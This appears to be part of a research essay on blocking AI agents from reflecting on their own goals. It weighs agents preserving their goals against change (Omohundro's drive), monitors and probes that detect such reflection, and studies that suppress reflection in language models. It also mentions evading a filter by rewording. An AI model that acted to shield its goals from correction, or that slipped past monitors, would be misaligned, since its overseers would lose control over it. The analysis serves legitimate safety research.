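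London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a version of Good's theorem in which an agent examines an option by splitting it into finer versions. "Write the report" might become "leave out the complaints without saying so" and "leave them out, and label the report as covering performance only". Before the split, the agent values the option at an average of the two versions' values. Afterwards it can pick the better version, which is worth more than that average unless the two are equal. The theorem requires the agent to think that the versions might differ in value, and to expect that examining the option won't, on average, raise or lower its opinion of it.

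Such a split can sometimes settle a conflict between values without ranking them. The labelled report is arguably as honest as refusing the job and much more helpful, so the agent can choose it without deciding whether honesty matters more than helpfulness. London and Mohseni prove only that this can happen. If a seller rejects the label, the agent faces the conflict again.

The paper explicitly sets aside cases in which reflection transforms an agent's preferences, and considers only more precise versions of commitments the agent already has. But the theorem's formal conditions don't exclude those cases. Suppose the agent values both versions of the report at 5, and thinking about them arbitrarily leads it to value one at 10 and the other at 0. The average is still 5, so the conditions hold and the theorem counts a gain of 5, even though nothing has improved by the original goal. An agent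 therefore can't use the theorem to find out whether it is clarifying its goal or changing it.

### How likely must replacement be?

A toy example shows when blocking reflection benefits an agent. Suppose the agent sees two possible readings of its goal. By the standard of that goal, acting on the right reading is worth 10 and acting on the wrong one is worth 0. Reflection finds the right reading, but with probability $q$ it leaves the agent with a new goal, and acting on the new goal is worth 0 by the standard of the old one.

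If the two readings are equally likely, acting without reflection is worth 5 and reflecting is worth $10(1-q)$, so a block helps only if $q$ exceeds 0.5. If the agent is already 90% confident in one reading, acting on it is worth 9, and a block helps once $q$ exceeds 0.1. In general, an agent with confidence $p$ in the more likely reading does better with a block when $q > 1-p$.

| Confidence in the likelier reading | Value of acting without reflection | Most that reflection could add | Block pays if $q$ exceeds |
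|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The third column also shows how much an agent loses from a complete block if it would never have changed its goal. The loss is small when the goal is clear and large when it is unclear, and an unclear goal is what gave Herd's agent a reason to reflect. Reflection also takes time. London and Mohseni show that if each round of reflection has a fixed penalty and adds less than the one before, an agent should stop once the penalty for the next round would exceed what it adds. If the penalty for reflecting is 2 and the agent is 90% confident, it shouldn't reflect even without a block, so it loses nothing from one.

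These thresholds depend heavily on how bad the new goal is. If the new goal's choices score 5 instead of 0 by the old goal, a block is never worthwhile at even odds, and at 90% confidence it is worthwhile only once $q$ exceeds 0.2. If the new goal makes the agent destructive, with a score of −90, the thresholds drop to 0.05 at even odds and 0.01 at 90% confidence. Developers who fear that kind of change could reasonably install a block even if it makes the agent worse at nearly every task.

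Replacement may also outlast the task that caused it, for instance if the agent keeps its notes. Suppose each of 100 tasks raises a new question about the goal, the agent is 90% confident each time, and each reflection carries a 1% risk of permanent replacement. For a single decision, reflecting is better, since 0.01 is well below the threshold of 0.1. But over all 100 tasks, the expected total is about 628 for an agent that always reflects and 900 for a blocked one. If one reflection could settle the question for every task, the expected total from reflecting once would be 990. So an agent that rarely needs to reflect can accept a much higher risk each time it does.

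A block that stops the agent only from replacing its goal preserves the full value of 10 for any $q$, provided the agent finishes clarifying its present goal before the block intervenes. If the block cuts reflection short and the agent has to guess, the value is $10(1-q) + 10pq$. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.2$, that is 9, compared with 8 for an agent with no block and 5 for one that can't reflect at all.

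### Choosing not to know

Economists have studied agents that have good reason to avoid information. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models someone with time-inconsistent preferences, whose priorities shift as the moment of choice approaches. This person can consume something that affects their future welfare by an unknown amount. They can learn the amount for free, but they can't bind their later selves to a decision.

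This example, with invented numbers, shows how learning can leave someone worse off. Smoking tomorrow gives a pleasure of 1 and a later harm that is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3. Today, the smoker weighs the pleasure and the harm equally and wants to abstain either way. Tomorrow, they will count the later harm at half its size. If they still don't know how large it is, they will count it as half the average of 2.25, which is more than 1, and abstain. If they have learned that it is 1.5, they will count it as 0.75 and smoke, a net loss of 0.5 by today's weighting. If they have learned that it is 3, they will abstain, as they would have without knowing. On average, finding out leaves them worse off by 0.25.

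In the model, each successive self may stop learning at certain points for this kind of reason. Carrillo and Mariotti find that every equilibrium with such strategic ignorance is better for all the selves than the equilibrium in which they learn everything.

The smoking example matches goal reflection only in part. The smoker's later self has different priorities whether or not the smoker looks up the harm, and only uses the information as an excuse. In goal reflection, the thinking itself changes the priorities. But both cases depend on a disagreement between the agent that decides whether to learn something and the later agent that will use it.

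Even an agent whose goals never change may have reason to refuse information. Neth describes a gambler, Ann, who can watch the first toss of a possibly biased coin before betting on the second. If she watches, she will either update correctly and make a modest bet worth 1/3 to her, or overreact and make a reckless one worth −2. Not looking is worth 0, so she should look away if her chance of overreacting is more than 1/7. Neth also proves that, under fairly mild conditions, any chance of updating wrongly makes free information harmful in some decision. Likewise, in the toy example, for any $q$ above zero there is some level of confidence at which the agent should leave its goal alone.

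### Preserving goals and clarifying them

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable systems would try to preserve their goals. A machine built to make paperclips predicts that it would make fewer with a different goal, so it has a reason to avoid the change. He also expected such systems to try to clarify their goals. His example is a chess program that must also play checkers and has to decide how to weigh one game against the other (Self-Aware Systems, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, 2009).

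The two incentives are compatible. Clarifying a goal raises $p$ and preserving it lowers $q$, so an agent with both incentives would have reason to block only replacement. But the chess program also shows a problem with the toy example, which assumes that the agent has a single present goal by which to judge the outcome. Suppose the program settles on chess nine times out of ten. This may clarify the goal of the program as a whole, but it comes close to replacing the goal of whatever part favours checkers.

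The same problem arises when a dominant drive, such as the drive to finish reports, causes the block. Reflection might lead the agent to conclude that some reports shouldn't be finished, so $q$ for that drive could be well above 0.5 even when reflection doesn't threaten the agent's broader goal of being helpful and honest. The block could then be a net benefit judged by the drive alone, but still make the agent worse at what its developers want.

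### Can an agent know the risk?

The reasoning so far depends on knowing $q$, but a bounded agent, meaning one with limited time and computing power, seems to have no way of finding it. To judge how likely a line of thought is to change its goal, the agent would have to follow the thought at least part of the way, which is already part of the reflection it is trying to avoid.

The best reply is that $q$ can be estimated by observing similar agents. Ann can watch what happens to friends who resemble her, and so learn that she might overreact without doing it herself. Developers can similarly let copies of a model reflect in isolation and count how many end up with different goals. Stroganov's experiment with self-written system prompts is a crude start on this. The estimate doesn't have to be precise. At even odds, the agent should reflect whether $q$ is 0.05 or 0.3.

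This answers the objection for $q$ reasonably well, as long as the copies face the same sort of questions as the original. The agent's confidence in its present reading may be harder to get right. An agent that has never examined its goal could easily be 90% confident in a reading that is right only 60% of the time. With $q$ at 0.2, it would choose the block, expecting 9 instead of 8, but would get 6. Developers could catch the error by checking how often the agent's unreflective guesses are right, but for a goal as vague as being helpful, they would first have to agree on the right answers.

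## What must a block detect, and what does detection cost?

A block must distinguish thoughts about the model's own goals from all other thoughts. It doesn't have to estimate how likely each one is to change those goals, because it can stop them all. But it isn't obvious how a model could recognise a thought about its own goals without having the thought. Philosophers and psychologists have argued over the human version of this problem for most of a century.

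### The censor objection

Sigmund Freud held that a kind of censor in the mind represses some of people's wishes, keeping them from becoming conscious. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre objected that the censor must be able to tell a shameful desire from hunger if it holds back one and lets the other through. Something in the mind is therefore fully aware of the desire, he argued, and splitting the mind into a censor and a self only changes where that awareness is. Sartre pointed to patients who become evasive just as their analyst gets close to the truth. They could hardly time this so well if no part of them knew the truth.

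*A psychological “how-possibly” model of repression* (Krickel, 2024) restates the problem in terms of attention. To ignore a thought because of its content, a person must know that content, and so must already have paid attention to the thought.

Some philosophers accept the split and treat the deceiving part of the mind as an agent with its own beliefs and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains that this removes the paradox but leaves a picture of the mind that is puzzling in other ways. With AI, the split is just an engineering decision. A second network can read everything the model writes and recognise goal reflection that the model itself doesn't recognise. Seeing that a passage is about whether honesty should outrank helpfulness also takes much less work than deciding whether it should. But developers have to pay for a monitor that understands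 what it reads, and the monitor can't catch reflection the model doesn't write down unless it can also read the model's internal activity.

The other common reply is that the detector can be crude. Mark Johnston, Alfred Mele and Annette Barnes all explain self-deception without any intention to deceive. In the encyclopedia's example, Allison is anxious about the possibility that her daughter has learning difficulties, and the anxiety leads her to misread the evidence. No part of her mind has to recognize the truth first and decide to hide it.

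Krickel describes how such a mechanism could develop. Suppose someone has fallen in love with her best friend's partner. At first she recognises the feeling for what it is, feels guilty, and impulsively turns her attention to her work. After many repetitions, the feeling triggers this switch automatically, without her recognising what she feels. Krickel offers this as an account of how repression could work and leaves testing it to later research.

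In this account, the knowledge that Sartre demanded is present at the start but unnecessary later. A trained block could develop the same way. During training, a grader recognises goal reflection and penalises it, and the model develops a reflex against whatever usually comes just before it. In the agent writing the product report, phrases like "why am I doing this", or the conflict between honesty and the seller's request, might trigger the reflex without any need for it to involve understanding.

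Detection this crude leads to over-blocking. The woman in Krickel's example changes the subject whenever her friend wants to talk about the friend's own relationship problems, and can't explain why. Those conversations are harmless, and her friend presumably needs them. Early signs appear before it is clear whether a thought concerns the agent's values or something harmless, such as a badly organised spreadsheet, so a reflex that responds to them will stop both kinds of thought.

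### White bears

*Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, 1987) reported what happens when people deliberately try to keep a thought out. Thirty-four students each sat alone with a tape recorder, said whatever came to mind, and rang a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. Half tried not to think of one for five minutes, then tried to think of one for another five. The other half did the tasks in reverse order.

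While trying not to think of the bear, the students rang the bell or mentioned the bear almost seven times on average. The unwanted thoughts usually came in the silence after a student had finished a sentence about something else. When later free to think of the bear, students who had suppressed the thought first reported it about 22 times, compared with 16 for students who started with that task. In a second experiment, students who had a specific thought to turn to instead were less preoccupied with the bear afterwards.

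People who must ring a bell at each thought of a bear have to keep checking for those thoughts, so the bell itself might explain the results. In a follow-up, one group didn't use the bell and another didn't speak, and the pattern of correlations that had accompanied the rebound was the same. But every group still had to report the thought in some way, so the follow-up didn't completely remove the checking.

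Daniel Wegner later built his theory around this checking in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). He proposed that controlling one's mind takes two processes. An operating process searches for thoughts that fit the intended state, such as anything that isn't a bear. A monitoring process searches for thoughts that don't fit, to find out whether the operating process is needed. The operating process is deliberate and requires more mental capacity than the monitor, which is automatic and unconscious. Wegner argued in *When the Antidote is the Poison* that under stress, distraction or time pressure, the monitor's effects can outweigh those of the operating process and bring about the state the person was trying to avoid. The two processes usually work, and *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (2009) credits the monitor with preventing most such errors.

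In Wegner's theory, detecting an unwanted thought takes little effort. Finding something else to think about takes more, and suppression fails when a person is too busy to do it. If a model's block worked the same way, it would interfere most on the hardest tasks, where the model has the least capacity to spare.

### Forbidden words in language models

The instruction "do not mention white bears" puts white bears in the model's prompt. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tested whether a model given such an instruction drops the concept internally or only avoids the word. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and two other models of about the same size, with 17 concepts ranging from knives to religion. Each request, such as "Describe an arctic environment", came in several versions. One added nothing, one asked for the concept, one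 forbade it by name, and one forbade it by describing it without naming it.

To look for the concept inside the model, they trained linear probes. A probe takes the activations $h$ at some layer and computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe learns the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ from examples with and without the concept, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1.

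Llama never used the word when the prompt forbade it, compared with 10% of replies when the prompt left it out and 48.3% when the prompt asked for it. But probes still detected the forbidden concept in the model's activations. At the layer where the contrast was largest, with activations averaged over all tokens, the probe score was 0.79 when the concept was forbidden and 0.16 when it was absent.

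Ramnauth and Scassellati found that, overall, concepts the prompt requested were the easiest to recover, forbidden ones were somewhat harder, and absent ones were much harder. They did not consistently find the strong human effect, which would make forbidden concepts easier to recover than requested ones. A few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, attended more to the word when it was forbidden, although average attention to it fell slightly. The forbidden concept also leaked into the replies a little. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

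Part of this result is almost inevitable, because a prompt that forbids white bears has to name or describe them, and an average over all tokens will pick that up. When the probes read only the last token, the forbidden concept peaked in the first few layers and then faded, whereas a requested concept stayed strong.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring activations only while the model was writing something unrelated. Nine Claude models, up to Opus 4.1, copied out a sentence with instructions either to think about a particular word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. Lindsey then compared the activations on the copied sentence with a vector representing the word. In every model, the word's representation was weaker under "don't think" than under "think", but in most models it was still stronger than a baseline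 of other unrelated words. The gap between positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent when the instructions were replaced with remarks such as "I don't often think about aquariums", so the models were responding to the instruction and not just to a negative word. The representation disappeared by the final layer in Opus 4.1 but was still present there in the older Claude 3 models.

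A faint trace could mean that the model is monitoring for the word, as Wegner's theory would suggest. It could also be left over from reading the prompt, and neither experiment distinguishes between the two explanations.

Wegner's theory also predicts that suppression should fail under load. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested this on nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, with 5,000 prompts. Each prompt introduced a topic, forbade a word $X$, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. They then measured how likely the model was to produce $X$ next:

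$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(X \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the distracting text, ranked from 0 to 1 within each model, and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the average log-probability of the word after the longest distractors. A positive value counts as rebound. Text related to the topic produced the most rebound, grammatical filler less, and repetition the least. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no rebound and sometimes showed the reverse.

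This is weaker evidence for an ironic effect than it looks. Any word that has just appeared in a prompt is more likely to appear again soon, even if it isn't forbidden, and the baseline is the same prohibition followed by a long stretch of text. Mann and colleagues also compared each prompt with a matched one that had no prohibition, but the matched prompt also lacked the word. A fair test would include prompts that mention the word without forbidding it. They conclude that rebound grows with longer distractors, but their measure averages zero at the longest ones by definition. Their more useful result comes from disabling attention heads one at a time. Out of more than 1,000 heads, 15 to 20 typically accounted for at least 80% of the effect, so the circuitry may be quite small.

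Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that suppression makes a model keep track of what it is avoiding, in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They gave a model a question and its answer and asked for reasoning that leads from one to the other, which developers can use as training data. The model may argue backwards from the answer, and an obvious remedy is to tell it not to reveal the answer until the end.

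Peng and colleagues measured how much the answer steers the reasoning at each step:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

$Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer and $R$ the reasoning, and $H$ is entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. If seeing the answer makes the next token much easier to predict, the reasoning depends heavily on the answer. A strongly worded instruction to hide the answer slightly reduced the word overlap between the reasoning and the answer, from 41.9 to 40.5 on a scaled score, but the step-by-step dependence rose from 47.5 to 52.7. When the model first wrote an abstract plan and then followed it, the overlap dropped to 30.3 and the dependence to 33.3.

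They then trained other models on the reasoning, with mixed results. With the strong instruction, Qwen3-8B scored two points higher on a test of open-ended questions than it did after training on ordinary reasoning, but five points lower on a test of long conversations. The version that used plans improved on both. This resembles the students who did better with a specific thought to turn to, and suggests that developers should train an agent to return to its current subgoal instead of only penalising reflection. The comparison is limited because Peng's model had to reach the answer it was hiding, so consulting that answer was useful, whereas an agent that doesn't reflect on its goals never has to reach a conclusion about them.

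All four studies tested instructions to suppress a word, a concept or an answer that the prompt supplied. A block trained into the weights may work differently, because no instruction mentions the forbidden subject each time. It might be a reflex like the one Krickel describes, or training might remove the tendency to start such thoughts. People who repeatedly suppress a memory can lose some access to it. Reinforcement learning may also change how well a model controls its reasoning. Goal reflection is also harder to detect than thoughts of a white bear, because it has no fixed vocabulary and resembles much useful thinking.

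### Counting the wrong stops

Detection needn't take much computing power, and its mistakes are likely to be a much bigger problem. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B multiplies each of 4,096 activations by a weight and adds up the results, while the model itself uses about eight billion weights for every token.

Suppose one step in 10,000 is goal reflection, and a detector stops 99% of those steps and 1% of all others. In a million steps, it correctly stops 99 of the 100 that are goal reflection and wrongly stops about 10,000 of the other 999,900. So about 99 of every 100 stops are mistakes, even though the detector classifies 99% of each kind of step correctly.

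Developers can reduce the mistakes by making the detector demand stronger evidence before it stops anything, but then it misses more. To see how much more, assume that the detector gives each step a score, and that the scores for ordinary steps and for goal reflection form two bell curves of equal width. The 99% and 1% figures put the curves about 4.65 standard deviations apart. Moving the threshold then gives these results for a million steps:

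| Ordinary steps wrongly stopped | Goal reflection missed, out of 100 steps | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 59,000 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 9% |
| 100 | 18 | 45% |
| 10 | 35 | 87% |

Existing probes may be much worse than this. Ramnauth and Scassellati's probes, which used an average over all tokens, ranked a random example of the concept above a random non-example about 92% of the time. If scores still follow bell curves, a detector of that quality would catch only about 36% of goal reflection while wrongly stopping 1% of other steps. To catch 99%, it would have to stop 64% of all steps. Developers could surely do better, since these probes were trained on few examples, were tested against deliberately confusing non-examples, and in some cases used unhelpful layers. But the probes detected concepts like knives, which may be easier to detect than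 goal reflection.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Mele uses a similar idea to explain why people don't deceive themselves about everything they would like to be true. In his example, Josh loves a certain chocolate and needs a lot of evidence before he will believe that exploited farmers produce it. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, he would need much less, because being wrong would damage his credibility. Developers could have the block stop more thoughts when an agent controls something dangerous and fewer when it is fixing a bug.

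A block that wrongly stops 1% of steps does so about 10,000 times in a million steps. If the model only has to retry each stopped step, this adds only about 1% to the number of steps. The damage is serious if each wrong stop ends a useful line of thought, because an agent has only a 37% chance of completing even 100 steps without one.

The errors also won't be spread evenly. Suppose the agent reconsiders its approach to the task in one step out of 50, or 20,000 in a million. These steps look a lot like goal reflection, so they might account for half of the 10,000 wrong stops. The agent would then lose a quarter of its opportunities to abandon a failing approach, even though the detector's overall error rate would still be 1%.

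Misses can also do serious harm if one completed reflection is enough to change the goal permanently. If each of the 100 reflective steps is a complete thought, a detector that catches 99% of them has a 63% chance of letting at least one through. The risk is much lower when each reflection takes several steps. If the 100 steps belong to 20 reflections of five steps each, and the block needs to catch only one step in each, even the detector that misses 18% of steps would let a whole reflection through only about once in 300 million steps, with 100 wrong stops per million. This assumes that the detector's errors are independent, which is unlikely, because a model that writes "ten" to get past a filter for "10" can do it five times in a row.

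## How much do language models lose when reflection is suppressed?

The damage from wrongly blocking a thought depends on how useful the thought was. Several groups have suppressed a more common kind of reflection than goal reflection, in which a model doubts or rechecks its work, and counted how many more problems the model got wrong.

These studies test reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. The models tend to use words like "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" when they reconsider, so the reflection is easy to find and seems easy to remove.

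### Banning the word "wait"

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, listed words that signal reflection, including "but", "check" and "maybe", and lowered their scores so far that a model would almost never choose them. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition for school students, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0% and its reasoning became 31% shorter. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.4% and its reasoning became 14% shorter. These differences in accuracy are tiny: QwQ-32B's gain is two more correct answers out of 150. An older method that tries to skip the reasoning altogether cut accuracy to 40% for QwQ-32B and 20% for Qwen3-32B.

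Some models lost much more. Three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating text from stronger models, dropped by more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues blame the imitation, but these models were also less than half the size of Qwen3-32B, so size could explain the drop. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which reasons about images, wrote 60% less on the EMMA-mini test, and its score fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

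Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tried a longer list on two small models that imitate DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They either told the model in its prompt to write formally and avoid the words, or blocked the words directly. The four tests were BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), MMLU-Pro (academic questions), AIME 2024 and GSM8K (simple word problems). This is how often the first attempt was right:

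| Model | Test | No suppression | Told to avoid the words | Words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0% | 33.1% | 28.5% |
| 1.5B | MMLU-Pro | 7.7% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 6.7% | 10.1% |
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| 7B | MMLU-Pro | 38.7% | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.4% |
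| 7B | GSM8K | 91.2% | 87.7% | 89.5% |

Suppression helped in eight of the 16 comparisons and hurt in the other eight. It looked better when the models had 16 attempts at each problem. For example, the 7B model solved 58.8% of AIME problems at least once with the words blocked, up from 48.1%.

Part of that improvement probably comes from the 4,096-token limit on the models' output. With a limit of about 32,000, the same 7B model averages nearly 14,000 tokens on AIME 2024 and gets about half the problems right, so the lower limit must have cut off many answers. Under that limit, anything that makes the model briefer helps it finish. On GSM8K, where answers are short enough that the limit rarely matters, both kinds of suppression lowered first-attempt accuracy at both model sizes.

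Yu and colleagues also had another model judge whether each response still contained reflection. When they told the 7B model to avoid reflection words on GSM8K, most of its reflective answers stopped containing reflection, and its accuracy fell by 3.5 points. When they blocked the words instead, the model still reflected in almost every case, and its accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The 3.5-point loss may come from having to obey any list of banned words, because telling the model to avoid unrelated words, such as "near" and "large", lowered its accuracy to 87.6%, about the same as avoiding the reflection words.

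### Removing only the reflections that confirm

A less crude method is to remove only the reflections that aren't useful. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared the probability of "wait" with that of other words the model might have written in its place. "Wait" was usually clearly the most likely word when the reflection went on to find an error or change something, but it was less likely when the reflection only confirmed an earlier step. So they blocked "wait" only where its probability was below a threshold.

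They tested five models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights on AIME 2024, GSM8K and two other mathematics tests. With the best threshold for each model, responses became 8% to 19% shorter, and average accuracy changed by no more than 0.7 points. But at a threshold of 0.9, which also removes many confident second thoughts, all five models did worse on AIME 2024, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. Each of those scores comes from 240 answers, so any single drop could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain drops in all five. Results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, were erratic. The 7B model fell from 50.9% to 46.5% at a threshold of 0.7 but scored 51.0% at 0.9.

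Liu and colleagues also applied the suppression during reinforcement learning, which is closer to how a developer might install a block. Training the 1.5B model to give short correct answers, without any blocking, brought it to 66.6%. Blocking unconfident "waits" in a quarter of the training responses gave 65.7%, and blocking them in every response gave 62.3%. They suspect that blocking everywhere also shortened the wrong answers, which the training needs as a contrast. If so, a different kind of training might avoid this problem.

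### Turning reflection up and down

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, changed the model's internal activity instead of its vocabulary. They averaged the activations just before a model wrote "wait", averaged the activations at similar points where no reflection followed, and took the difference as a vector $v$. While the model was working, they replaced its activation $h$ at one layer with

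$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\, v\, \langle h, v\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the activation already points towards reflection. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies that part and a negative one shrinks it. The results for two small R1 models were as follows, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

| Model | Test | Reflection suppressed | Normal | Reflection enhanced |
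|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 83.2% (3,716) | 84.1% (4,755) | 87.4% (9,458) |
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 27.3% (5,229) | 29.2% (6,118) | 33.5% (8,132) |
| 1.5B | GPQA Diamond | 13.8% (3,795) | 14.0% (4,250) | 18.9% (7,496) |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 91.2% (2,439) | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.5% (8,959) |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 52.9% (3,319) | 55.8% (4,558) | 58.2% (5,684) |
| 7B | GPQA Diamond | 26.5% (3,120) | 27.1% (3,696) | 34.6% (6,513) |

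Suppressing reflection lowered accuracy every time, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, and shortened the text by 11% to 32%. Enhancing reflection raised accuracy every time. Extra length doesn't fully explain the gain, because adding "wait" to the 1.5B model's answers to make it continue produced even more text on MATH-500 but a lower score, 85.5%. The GPQA figures are less trustworthy, because a score of 14% is below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, which suggests that many answers were unfinished or unreadable.

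This is the cleanest evidence of the three that reflecting on one's work helps. It doesn't show how much a model would lose without any reflection, because Zhu and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention based on how well it performed on a sample of the problems. They also found that a vector taken from science questions worked nearly as well on mathematics. This is useful for efficiency, but it makes it harder to block reflection on a single subject, since turning this vector down to weaken reflection on goals would also weaken reflection on spreadsheets.

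### Why the loss is often small

Most written reflection doesn't change a model's answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. They marked every point where a model had arrived at a possible answer and counted the text between one such point and the next as reflection. More than 90% of this reflection left the answer unchanged, and mostly less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

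Asking for reflection doesn't make it useful either. In the long tasks *ReFlect* (2026) describes, models had to fill in a reflection after each step but mostly wrote boilerplate, such as a statement that nothing contradicted earlier steps. Qwen changed course in one of 60 runs, switching from one wrong answer to another, and Llama never did.

Models can also keep the useful part of reflection by expressing it in other words. With "wait" and similar words blocked, one of Yu's models wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and corrected its answer. In an example from Wang's experiment, Qwen3-32B normally derived the same piece of algebra five times. With the words banned, it still discarded a false solution and checked the final numbers, then stopped. Similarly, forbidden concepts stayed active inside models told not to mention them.

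One reason not to carry the small figures over to a block on goals is that Kang's measure counts only reflection after a first answer. It does not count cases where a model abandons a hopeless method halfway through its first try, but the argument from planning depends on this ability to step back.

The other reason comes from a training experiment by Kang and colleagues. They trained two ordinary models on worked solutions cut off at either the first or the sixth appearance of the answer, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models that saw more reflection scored about 4 points higher, but nearly all of the gain was in their first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflection showed the models several ways to solve the same problem. Blocking reflection during training could therefore make a model's first attempts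 worse, and that effect might be overlooked.

### When reflection corrects errors

A model that rereads its own algebra gets no new information. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that self-correction without outside feedback is unreliable and can lower accuracy. In a comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest model corrected 16.7%, perhaps because the errors a strong model still makes are harder to fix.

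An agent gets new information when its actions fail. Researchers have tested several systems in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) keeps lessons from earlier attempts and succeeded on 96.3% of tasks. Its success rate fell to 86.8% without the lessons from failures and to 61.2% without any memory. On tasks that involve two objects, removing the failure lessons lowered success from 100% to 80.4%. In *FISRF* (2026), removing such lessons lowered success from 94.8% to 88.8% and made the remaining reflection 27.5% more expensive. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) trained agents to notice and repair their failures. Leaving out the most valuable part of that training lowered the score from 45.9 to 41.3 on one set of noisy tasks and from 12.3 to 8.9 on another.

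These losses are mostly larger than those in mathematics, but the comparison isn't quite fair because removing stored lessons only takes away the results of past reflection, and the agent can still reflect now.

The effect of removing reasoning also depends on where an agent keeps its conclusions. *DeepTool* (2026) reports that carrying an agent's reasoning forward from one tool call to the next improved its results on all seven tests, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports the largest gains on long searches and software tasks. But in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues deleted most of an agent's past reasoning on 260 long tasks, and its average reward rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718. They argue that an agent can do without its past reasoning once the results are in a file, in code or in a tool's output. When a conclusion existed only in the reasoning,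 the agent later had to reason or plan again in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% when the conclusion had been saved elsewhere.

Goal reflection resembles both groups in some ways. An agent that considers whether honesty should outrank helpfulness gets no error message if it decides badly, which suggests that this reflection would often be as useless as rereading algebra. But the agent's conclusions about what its user really wants are seldom recorded in any file. If a block deletes such a conclusion, the agent has to do without it or work it out again, which the block may also prevent.

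### Keeping values out of an answer

Only one of these studies suppressed thoughts about values. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models from different developers 100 questions each, with and without an instruction to leave out ethical considerations. In one question, the user has missed a work deadline and hurt the whole team. The added instruction is to give a practical plan for damage control and self-protection without discussing ethics or honesty.

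The models judged each other's responses without knowing which model had written them. They classed a response as clean suppression if no values remained in it, even disguised as strategy. With the instruction, between 65% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 96% (Qwen3.7-Max) of responses were classed this way, compared with 1% to 14% without it. Claude Opus 4.7 openly resisted on 25 questions, usually by giving the advice while objecting to the instruction. GPT-5 resisted on 21, usually by withholding the advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted once, and the other three models never did.

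The judges agreed well on whether a model had resisted but much less on whether a compliant answer was entirely free of values, so the 65% and 96% figures are rough.

The study didn't measure whether the advice got worse. Its questions deliberately have no correct answers, and the judges classified responses by type rather than rating their quality. There is some reason to expect a loss, though. Without the instruction, 17% to 68% of responses, depending on the model, presented values as strategy, for example by recommending honesty because it reduces risk. Someone who has let down their team may well need that advice, and leaving it out could make a plan worse even at protecting them.

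Forbidding a consideration may do little to remove it from a model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 obeyed such an instruction on all 100 questions, but on 83 of them it mentioned the forbidden consideration in its visible reasoning before setting it aside.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments blocks goal reflection. A model that can't write "wait" can still reason about whether it should care about honesty. A model that leaves ethics out of a reply about a deadline can still examine its own values and check its arithmetic. The first group of studies measured accuracy but suppressed a different kind of reflection, and Jalal-Kamali's study came closer to suppressing goal reflection but didn't measure performance.

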